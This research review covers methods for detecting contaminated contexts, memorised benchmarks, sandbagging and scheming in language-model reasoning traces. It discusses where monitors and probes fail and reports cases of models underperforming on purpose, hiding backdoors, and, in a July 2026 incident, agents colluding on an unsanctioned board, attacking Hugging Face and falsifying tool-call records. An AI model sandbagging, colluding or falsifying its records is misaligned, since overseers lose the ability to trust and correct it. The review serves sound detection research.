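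A detector based on trace length can miss a contaminated context, because traces can be close to their normal length while accuracy is still reduced. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with irrelevant text added. With about 32,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges in the prompt, the training lengthened its traces on MATH500 from 1,611 to 2,606 tokens, close to the 2,869 it wrote for the problem alone. But accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%, well below its 96.1% without the exchanges.

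### Mistakes from a model's own replies

In a conversation, the suspect material is often something the model wrote itself. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for code that plots data with a method called UMAP, and later asks to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The model copies a setting meant for UMAP into the new code and introduces a bug when its earlier reply is in the context, but writes correct code when that reply is left out.

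Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer 729 turns from 150 real conversations. A language model judged that 104 of the answers (14.3%) carried over something harmful from an earlier reply, such as a false fact, unsuitable code or an interpretation the user had already corrected. In the main set-up, the earlier replies came from chat logs, so the mistakes GPT-5.2 carried over were often another model's, presented as its own.

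For the 96 flagged answers in the three most common categories, the researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found none of the problems in the new answers. This suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the problems, rather than the length of the conversation. However, GPT-5.2 might have avoided some of the mistakes on a second attempt even with the original replies in place. Regenerating the answers with an unchanged history would show how many. The judge was also looking for errors carried over from earlier replies, and the unrelated text contained none to carry over.

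### Which comparison would catch each kind?

The four studies look at different effects, and none uses the others' methods. The following predictions are based on how the methods work.

| Contamination | What changes | Likely to detect it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personal details | The values the steps appeal to | Distance between sequences of value labels | Trace length, general step labels |
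| Wrong drafts | The structure of the solution | Tree edit distance to the draft | General step labels |
| Long irrelevant text | The number of checks | Trace length, counts of checking steps, edit distance | Plain DTW, searches for the text's content |
| Earlier replies | Particular facts, names or settings | Smith-Waterman comparison with the earlier replies | Step labels, embeddings of whole answers |

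For example, if irrelevant text changes a trace from PCVVVA to PCVA, the edit distance is 2, but the plain DTW distance is 0 because DTW matches all three Vs to the single V.

If the suspect material is a wrong draft or an earlier reply, you can also compare the trace with that material. This can be more informative than comparing clean and contaminated traces because it shows where a change came from. A trace can differ from clean ones for many reasons, but if it repeats an unusual setting from an earlier reply, the setting probably came from that reply. This comparison doesn't work for Shakespeare text, which changes the reasoning without appearing in it.

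### When there is no clean run

In a deployed system, an analyst usually has one trace and a context that may contain dozens of documents and messages, and doesn't know which of them, if any, is contaminated. Removing each of 30 messages in turn and sampling five traces every time takes 150 extra runs. If two messages contain the same error, removing only one may change nothing. An agent that has already sent emails or edited files can't simply repeat its run unless the developer can simulate the environment.

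Removing material can also make the answer worse because the model needed it. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user turns after the first make sense on their own. The rest depend on something earlier, and the models' answers became much worse when the researchers deleted the whole history. So a difference between the two runs could mean either that the history misled the model or that it contained necessary information.

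Replacing the material avoids some of this, but the replacement can have its own effects. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologised in one case for having written garbage. One-sentence summaries look more natural, and answers based on them were often as good as or better than answers based on the full replies. A summary can still preserve the original mistake. If summaries work this well, a developer might use them routinely, which could prevent some contamination without detecting it.

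The alternative is to compare the trace with normal traces for other questions, but this loses the advantage of a paired control. Qwen3.5-27B used an average of 12,364 tokens on graduate-level science questions with no added text, and 16,415 on olympiad problems that followed text from Shakespeare. The Shakespeare text shortened the olympiad traces, but they would still look unusually long against a baseline of science questions. The drift that Fang and colleagues measured would be even harder to detect, since it is modest even when every question has a control.

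A practical compromise is to rerun a small random sample of conversations with the history removed or summarised. This would give an estimate of how often the history changes the reasoning, but it wouldn't identify every affected conversation.

### Contamination of the training data

In AI research, "contamination" can also mean that benchmark questions ended up in a model's training data, so that a high score partly reflects memory. Changing the prompt cannot remove the suspect material, because it is in the model's parameters. A true control would be a second model trained the same way but without those questions, but outsiders almost never have one.

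He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, look for signs of memory inside the model. Their trajectory runs through the model's layers at a single position, where the answer begins, instead of along the trace. At each layer, they use the logit lens to estimate which digit the model favours:

$$p_\ell(d) = \frac{P_\ell(d)}{\sum_{i=0}^{9} P_\ell(i)}$$

$P_\ell(d)$ is the total probability that layer $\ell$ gives to tokens for the digit $d$, and $p_\ell(d)$ is that probability divided by the total for all digits. If a layer gives 0.06 to the digit 2 and 0.04 to all the other digits together, then $p_\ell(2)$ is 0.6. A small neural network receives these values from every layer, along with their entropy, maximum and changes from one layer to the next. The idea is that a model settles on a remembered answer in earlier layers than an answer it has to work out.

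On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for questions in their original wording and between 0.84 and 0.93 for French translations. At a fixed alarm threshold, contamination was much harder to detect in some translated questions. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the detector caught only 20% of the contaminated translations, though it rarely raised false alarms.

The two groups of questions differ in more than whether the model had seen them. The contaminated ones come from MATH500 and AIME contests up to 2024, and include only questions whose text the model could complete word for word. The clean ones come from AIME 2025 and two other, newer collections. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise a question's type or difficulty instead of whether the model had seen it. For example, a model may also settle early on the answer to an easy question it has never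 seen. When He and colleagues applied their detector to the mathematics questions in MMLU, it classed 94.9% as seen. The model was much more accurate on those, which could be because it had seen them or because they were easier.

A second experiment comes closer to a paired comparison because it tests the same questions before and after training. He and colleagues took questions that the detector almost always classed as clean, trained the model on them 32 times, and applied the detector again. The share classed as contaminated rose from 2.2% to 45.1%, so exposure does affect the signal. But the detector still classed more than half of the questions as clean, even though the model could complete 78.5% of the full set word for word after this training. Training the model just as heavily on other questions would show whether the change is specific to the questions it has seen.

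Contamination is harder to detect in reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors, but not LogitTrace. Some could at first detect contamination introduced early in training, but their signals weakened after reinforcement learning, while the benchmark scores stayed inflated. When the contamination came at the end of an advanced reasoning model's training, most detectors did little better than guessing.

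Many of these detectors assume that a model is noticeably more confident on questions it has seen than on similar ones it hasn't. Wang and colleagues found that contaminated reasoning models also became more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, which removes the difference the detectors rely on. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model's score is clean. Testing the model on new questions of matched difficulty, written after its training ended, is a more direct check because it can't have memorised them.

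## Can comparing traces reveal sandbagging or scheming?

The cause of sandbagging or scheming would be a goal inside the model. An analyst can't simply delete that goal and rerun the question, as they could with suspect material in a contaminated context. They have to find a sign of the goal in the trace, or compare the model's behaviour in situations where the goal would and would not matter.

To detect sandbagging, the comparison has to distinguish a model that could have solved a problem from one that couldn't, when both give a wrong answer. One plausible sign is that the correct answer becomes the most probable one partway through a trace, but the model gives a different answer at the end. On the divisor problem, the probability of 21 might reach 0.98 after the third division, and the model might then answer 12. Honest models also abandon correct answers by chance, so the analyst would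 have to show that this happens more often when the model benefits from a low score.

Scheming is harder to detect. A trace might contain steps that serve the hidden goal, such as working out whether anyone will check the result, or it might lack steps that the model's actions depend on. To establish scheming, the analyst has to show both that the model took an unauthorised action and that a covert goal lay behind it.

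Confirmed natural examples are scarce because this kind of proof is rarely available. Most researchers therefore instruct or train a model to sandbag or scheme, so that they know which traces show the behaviour. Like faults planted in agent runs, this induced behaviour may not resemble what arises naturally.

Evaluators of real models have mostly relied on reading the traces. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to help judge that the model was probably not underperforming strategically (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also found many cases of cheating, so it could detect some misconduct, but this doesn't show that it would have detected sandbagging.

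### An audit with hidden sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues tested detection in a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password made it possible to prove that these two models could do better. The other three models were benign. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers, first in 160 person-hours without training the models, then in another 80 with permission to train them.

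The tests covered reasoning, programming, computer security, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model. It also had to support its accusations with clear evidence.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability, no training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
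| Oak | Sandbags on security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five models benign would have given three correct answers.

A model can sandbag without leaving any visible sign in its trace. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, although it read samples by hand and had language-model agents compare them with transcripts from a weaker model known to be benign. The agents compared the transcripts by reading them, not by sequence alignment.

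The benign models caused false alarms mainly because they looked odd. The red team had trained Baobab to overuse double negatives and repeat the options of multiple-choice questions, and had trained Maple to switch between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the weaker model with extra layers that did nothing, so it appeared larger than it was. The blue team expected more from a model of that size, so it became suspicious of ordinary failures, such as repeating commands that had already failed. One analysis agent found Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on science questions suspicious because it was so close to 50%.

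In a trial game whose benign models had no such habits, the blue team raised no false alarms. Measuring the distance between traces would have the same weakness, since Maple's switches between languages would put its traces far from any normal baseline.

The blue team also tried prompts that might raise a model's score, expecting sandbaggers to gain more because they were hiding ability. Benign models often gained as much or more, sometimes from unrelated text, and Cedar gained less than Yew.

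Probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. The blue team trained these simple classifiers to distinguish a model's hidden states on honest statements from those on dishonest ones, then applied them to the test transcripts. Cedar scored high on many tests, and a later analysis found lower scores when the prompt included the password. But Baobab's double negatives and repeated options also raised the scores, and the probes failed on Oak. Maple looked suspicious compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied baseline. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

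In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to one task in a test and measured how much their scores on that test rose. Cedar's large gains revealed that it was sandbagging. The team had no time to try this on the security tasks, where a later analysis found that Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points. However, Baobab, which was benign, also gained 10 points on the science questions.

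Such gains are hard to interpret because they include ordinary learning. The password raises Oak's score by only 13 points, so more than half of its 35-point gain probably came from something other than recovered ability. Taylor and colleagues conclude that this training is more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

The two games covered only ten models and one blue team. The red team trained the underperformance directly, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model whose trace included a plan to underperform might be easier to catch. None of the methods specifically measured the order of steps, so the game did not test sequence alignment. Cedar would probably be hard to detect that way, because careful readers with a reference model found nothing in the text.

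### Answer positions and attention heads

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for sandbagging in the answer letters a model chooses. Three small models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, once honestly and once when told to underperform. Only Llama-3-8B clearly complied, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%.

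When answering honestly, Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the ten letters. When sandbagging, it chose E for 51% of the questions, F for 17% and G for 12%. The entropy of its choices, divided by the maximum possible for ten letters, fell from 0.972 to 0.681.

Cacioli then rotated the options so that every answer had a new letter. Llama still chose E about half the time, so its preference depended mainly on the letter or its position. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A.

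The test Cacioli specified in advance gave an ambiguous result. It required Llama to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. About 31% would have matched if Llama had picked letters at random in the observed proportions both times. The preference for E is therefore clear across many questions but weak evidence about any one of them. Cacioli also notes that nobody yet knows how often other prompts produce the same pattern without sandbagging.

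*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The team measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads varied together across 400 questions, linked the 25% of pairs that did so most strongly, and grouped the heads into communities.

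Under a sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their own communities. In Mistral-24B, the average head had such links to 7.0% of all other heads under the honest prompt and 5.9% under the sandbagging prompt. The share fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points across all four models and all four grouping methods. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points.

These 16 comparisons are weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be, because the four grouping methods analyse the same links in each model. The rewording is also a weak control, because it leaves the task unchanged. A prompt that asked for something else unusual, such as the second-best answer, would help show whether the change is specific to sandbagging. Disabling the heads that lost the most links recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than disabling random heads, which is better evidence that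 these heads contribute to the underperformance.

Neither study uses the order of its data in time. Cacioli pools the final answers, so shuffling the questions would leave the entropy unchanged. Niyigaba and colleagues record the heads at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Both methods need many questions and give no score for a single trace.

### Do deceptive states last less long?

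In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which telling the truth has a downside. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models chose between an honest and a deceptive option, and when they answered immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning first made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

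These experiments measure what a model recommends, not whether it deceives anyone. A model that openly advises accepting the praise is hiding nothing from its user, so the results are only indirect evidence about scheming.

Yuan and colleagues tested how stable the answers were by rewording the dilemma, sampling a new trace, or adding noise to the hidden states. Deceptive answers switched more often than honest ones in all three tests. The team infers that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of the model's internal space.

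The overall preference for honesty could produce much of this difference. Suppose a model answers every dilemma at random, with an 80% chance of choosing honesty. On a second attempt, 20% of the honest answers and 80% of the deceptive ones would switch, even if neither kind of state was more stable. A fairer test would compare dilemmas where the model chooses honesty 70% of the time with dilemmas where it chooses deception 70% of the time.

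Another of their tests uses sentence order directly. The researchers cut traces after each sentence, made the model answer, and counted how many sentences in a row led to the same choice. If H stands for honest and D for deceptive, the sequence HHHDHHDD has honest segments of 3 and 2 sentences and deceptive segments of 1 and 2. The test used traces in which reasoning had changed the model's first answer, half from honest to deceptive and half the reverse. In Gemma-3-4B, honest segments were longer on average than deceptive ones, even in traces that ended in deception.

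Comparing the average lengths of honest and deceptive segments reveals little about their order. The segments alternate, so each trace has nearly the same number of both, and the ratio of their average lengths is close to the ratio of Hs to Ds. In the example, five Hs and three Ds give averages of 2.5 and 1.5. The finding therefore mostly means that the model favoured honesty at more points along the trace.

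Segments tended to get longer as the reasoning went on, and honest segments did so more consistently than deceptive ones. The correlation between a segment's position in the trace and its length averaged 0.77 for honest segments and 0.57 for deceptive ones.

Yuan and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash read traces from a larger Gemma model, cut off before the decision became explicit, and predict the choice. It was right for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception. Because it predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest traces, its predictions of deception were usually correct in a balanced sample, although it missed nearly half of the deceptive cases. Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance, but a rater who guessed would also get only half of the honest traces right.

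The reasoning in some of the missed traces may have favoured honesty until late, as the segments in Gemma-3-4B suggest. The earlier text would then contain little evidence of dishonesty.

### The geometry of evasive answers

*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) argues that deceptive reasoning leaves a geometric signature in a model's hidden states. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion each wrote 100 responses to five prompts. In every prompt, a user asks whether the assistant should disclose its earlier recommendation. The prompts also contain ready-made thoughts for the assistant, written to be honest, strategic, persuasive, deceptive or malicious.

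Three language models labelled how transparent each response was and whether it was explanatory, evasive or manipulative. Manson's measure adds up how far the hidden states move and how sharply they turn across the model's layers at each token, so it describes the processing of individual tokens more than the order of reasoning steps.

Manson emphasises a result for Gemma's honest prompt. With majority labels, the relation between geometry and transparency had a p-value of 0.555. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real relation, so this result gives no sign of one. When Manson kept only the responses on which all three labellers agreed, the p-value fell to 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Manson concludes that noisy labels had hidden a real pattern.

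The filtered test compares 60 low-transparency responses with only three medium-transparency ones, so a change to one of the three could easily reverse the outcome. The paper also reports p = 0.048 for the type of response, but judging by the counts, this test appears to compare the same 60 and three responses. Nearly all the remaining responses were evasive, even though the prompt was meant to produce honesty.

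The number of tests is another problem. Two models, five prompts and two kinds of label give 20 main tests, and Manson repeated the analysis after filtering. If no real relations existed and the tests were independent, at least one of the 20 p-values would fall below 0.05 in 64% of studies ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025, and the Gemma result of 0.048 is far above that.

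Before filtering, however, all ten tests for Llama and one for Gemma pass the stricter threshold. The relation in Llama is unlikely to be due to chance, but response length could explain it. The measure is a sum, so it can grow with response length, and explaining usually takes more words than avoiding the question. Explanatory responses did have higher values than evasive ones. Manson mentions dividing by response length only when discussing limitations, and reports no comparison between responses of similar length.

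Manson expected deception to make the path more complex, but the evasive responses had simpler paths. The measure may reflect how much the model explains rather than whether it is deceptive.

Filtering for agreement also removes the ambiguous cases a detector would have to handle in practice. On Gemma's transparency labels, the three labellers had an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma's deceptive prompt, all 61 responses left after filtering had the same label, so there were no differently labelled responses to compare them with.

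### Can a smaller model predict the next step?

In a LessWrong post, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues used a smaller model to look for missing reasoning. If a trace skips a step, the next one should be harder for the smaller model to predict. In the divisor example, the step after 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147 is to divide 462 by 147. If a trace jumps to 147 = 7 × 21 + 0 instead, the smaller model should assign that line a low probability.

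Their first measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the smaller model gives to each token of the trace. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.35. If the middle probability falls to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 4.98. In a typical 1,000-token trace, one token with a probability of 0.01 would raise the perplexity only from 1.350 to 1.356.

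In the second measure, the smaller model predicts each next sentence, and a judge decides whether the prediction captures the main idea of the real one. The trace's score is the share of sentences predicted correctly. Both measures use order, because they test each token or sentence against everything before it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the traces while solving programming problems. In some runs, the researchers also instructed it to hide a backdoor in the code. They then made altered copies of the traces by deleting random steps or by having Claude remove the passages about the backdoor. The smaller model was QwQ-32B, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also served as the judge.

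Traces that openly discussed the backdoor had about 20% higher perplexity on average than honest ones. With the backdoor passages removed, perplexity separated these traces from honest ones only slightly better than chance. The sentence method reached an AUROC of 0.925.

The sentence method also distinguished honest traces with random deletions from intact ones almost perfectly, so it seems to detect missing text whatever it was about. The researchers acknowledge that deleting passages is a crude imitation of skipped reasoning. If the model never wrote those steps, the trace might have no comparable break. Deletion also shortens a trace, which could affect its score because the first steps may be harder to predict than later ones. Comparing traces of equal length would test this.

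As a baseline, the researchers asked the much smaller Qwen3-8B whether each trace had skipped any reasoning. It flagged 13% of intact honest traces and 31% of honest traces with about a fifth of the steps deleted. It also flagged 52% of intact backdoor traces, which suggests its answers depended on something other than gaps. The sentence method used two stronger models, so part of its advantage may come from their ability. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same yes-or-no question would be a fairer baseline.

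### Probes, word counts and language-model monitors

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared methods for reading traces. They built nine tasks, such as predicting what a model will do next or detecting the effect of an intervention. These tasks have objective answers, which questions about scheming rarely do. The team tested each method on data similar to its training examples and on data that differed from them.

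The methods included GPT-5.2 as a monitor, several kinds of probe on hidden states, and TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those found in few traces. For most tasks, the score was the share of positive cases flagged multiplied by the share of negative cases not flagged. Guessing at random gives 0.25, and answering "yes" every time gives 0.

In one task, the methods had to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The team continued each trace 50 times from the point where it was cut off and kept only cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. Longer traces are more likely to be near their end, so the team balanced positive and negative cases within each 500-token length range. It also balanced them within each prompt, so that recognising an easy question would not help.

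On this task, every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on mathematical puzzles, even when trained on other subjects. GPT-5.2, used as a monitor, scored below chance in the same test. It answered "yes" for at least 93% of the traces, although the right answer was "yes" for only half. In the easier version, with familiar data, its confidence ratings ranked the traces a little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.62.

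On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-count method beat the best language-model monitor. The success of word counts matters for trace comparison because they ignore order. A sequence method that beats a language-model monitor may still do worse than counting words. The averages cover only seven main tasks and one monitor model, so the ranking could change with other tasks or better prompts. Most methods were close to chance at recognising traces that lead to an unusual answer.

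### How investigators read 1,300 agent runs

An incident in July 2026 provided natural examples of misconduct. About 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many wrote in their traces that the attack was outside their task.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR over six days at OpenAI and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

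Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, often with the help of sub-agents, and selected passages for the investigators to check. The investigators did not calculate distances between traces. For some questions, a classifier processed every transcript, and it found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in altering their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50% because they used looser criteria, so the result depended heavily on the definition.

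The investigators did use the order of events. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls. They could then show when each agent found the board, first wrote to it and joined the attack. They also matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check whether transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that produced them. They found that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

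Lining up runs by a shared event was more useful for this than matching them step by step, because two agents could do completely different work before finding the board and still join the attack for the same reason.

The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One reader's summary did not make clear that an agent had used a harmless-looking description to disguise a malicious change to a code repository. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the agents in the incident, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them.

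In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified some of the recorded tool calls, though apparently only in small tests. The classifier missed at least one known case. Sequence alignment would treat the falsified calls as real steps, so an analyst would need an independent log to detect them.

These runs would be valuable for testing detectors, but outsiders don't have them. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty raw excerpts from the chains of thought. The agents also discussed much of their misconduct openly, so success on these runs would not show that a detector could find a hidden goal.

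### A fair test

Most of the studies above either produced the behaviour on purpose or made little use of order:

| Study | Source of the behaviour | Use of order in time |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Training with a password | None measured separately |
| Cacioli | Instruction to underperform | None |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | Instruction to underperform | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | Choice in a dilemma | Length and growth of segments |
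| Manson | Thoughts written into the prompt | Little, as the path runs through layers |
| Ivanova, Wong and colleagues | Instruction to add a backdoor, then deletions | Prediction from earlier steps |
| Wijk and colleagues | Arose during a real test | Timeline of actions |

A fair test of trace comparison would start by running the model on the same tasks under four conditions. In the first, the model has no reason to underperform. In the second, the prompt gives it an incentive to do so, for example by saying that developers will restrict any model that scores too high. The third adds a neutral passage of the same length, because irrelevant text can shorten reasoning even without an incentive. In the fourth, the prompt asks for something unusual but harmless, such as changing languages, to test whether the detector just flags any unusual trace.

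A model doesn't always act on an incentive. In Cacioli's experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B was told to underperform but answered almost as accurately as before. Traces from such a model are useful negative examples, because a detector that flags them is reacting to the prompt instead of to sandbagging.

Repeated sampling can show how many failures the incentive caused. Suppose a model solves a problem in 19 of 20 attempts without the incentive and in 4 of 20 with it. If ordinary mistakes stay at 1 in 20, about 15 of the 16 failures come from the incentive. Repeating the test with the neutral passage would show whether longer prompts cause similar failures.

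The detector should then have to separate these deliberate failures from honest ones. If it compares deliberate failures with successes, it may only learn to recognise wrong answers. Honest failures on the same problem are rare when the model normally solves it, so researchers would need many samples, or a weaker model that can't solve it. If all the honest failures came from a weaker model, the detector could succeed by recognising which model wrote each trace.

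Trace length also needs to match. A simple method is to use balanced length ranges, as Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues did. If matching would discard too many traces, the researchers can instead test whether adding the detector's score improves a prediction based on length.

Researchers should choose the measure, the layer and the alarm threshold on one group of models and scenarios, then test them unchanged on others. Randomly splitting traces from the same model is not enough, because a detector can learn patterns specific to that model. The number of models matters as much as the number of traces, since ten thousand traces from two sandbagging models provide only two examples of how a model might sandbag.

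The main baseline should be a capable language model that reads the same text, with the same labelled examples and a tuned threshold. Word counts and trace length should also be baselines. Rerunning the sequence method on shuffled steps would show whether the order of the steps helps.

Detecting small differences between methods requires a lot of data. An AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07 with 100 deliberate and 100 honest failures, and about 0.02 with 1,000 of each. These figures assume independent traces, so 1,000 traces from 20 problems would be less informative than 1,000 from different problems.

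Finally, a company could run the unchanged detector on transcripts from a real incident, mixed with ordinary runs of the same tasks. People who haven't seen the detector's scores would label all the transcripts. The test should include far more ordinary runs than suspicious ones, because sandbagging and scheming may be rare.
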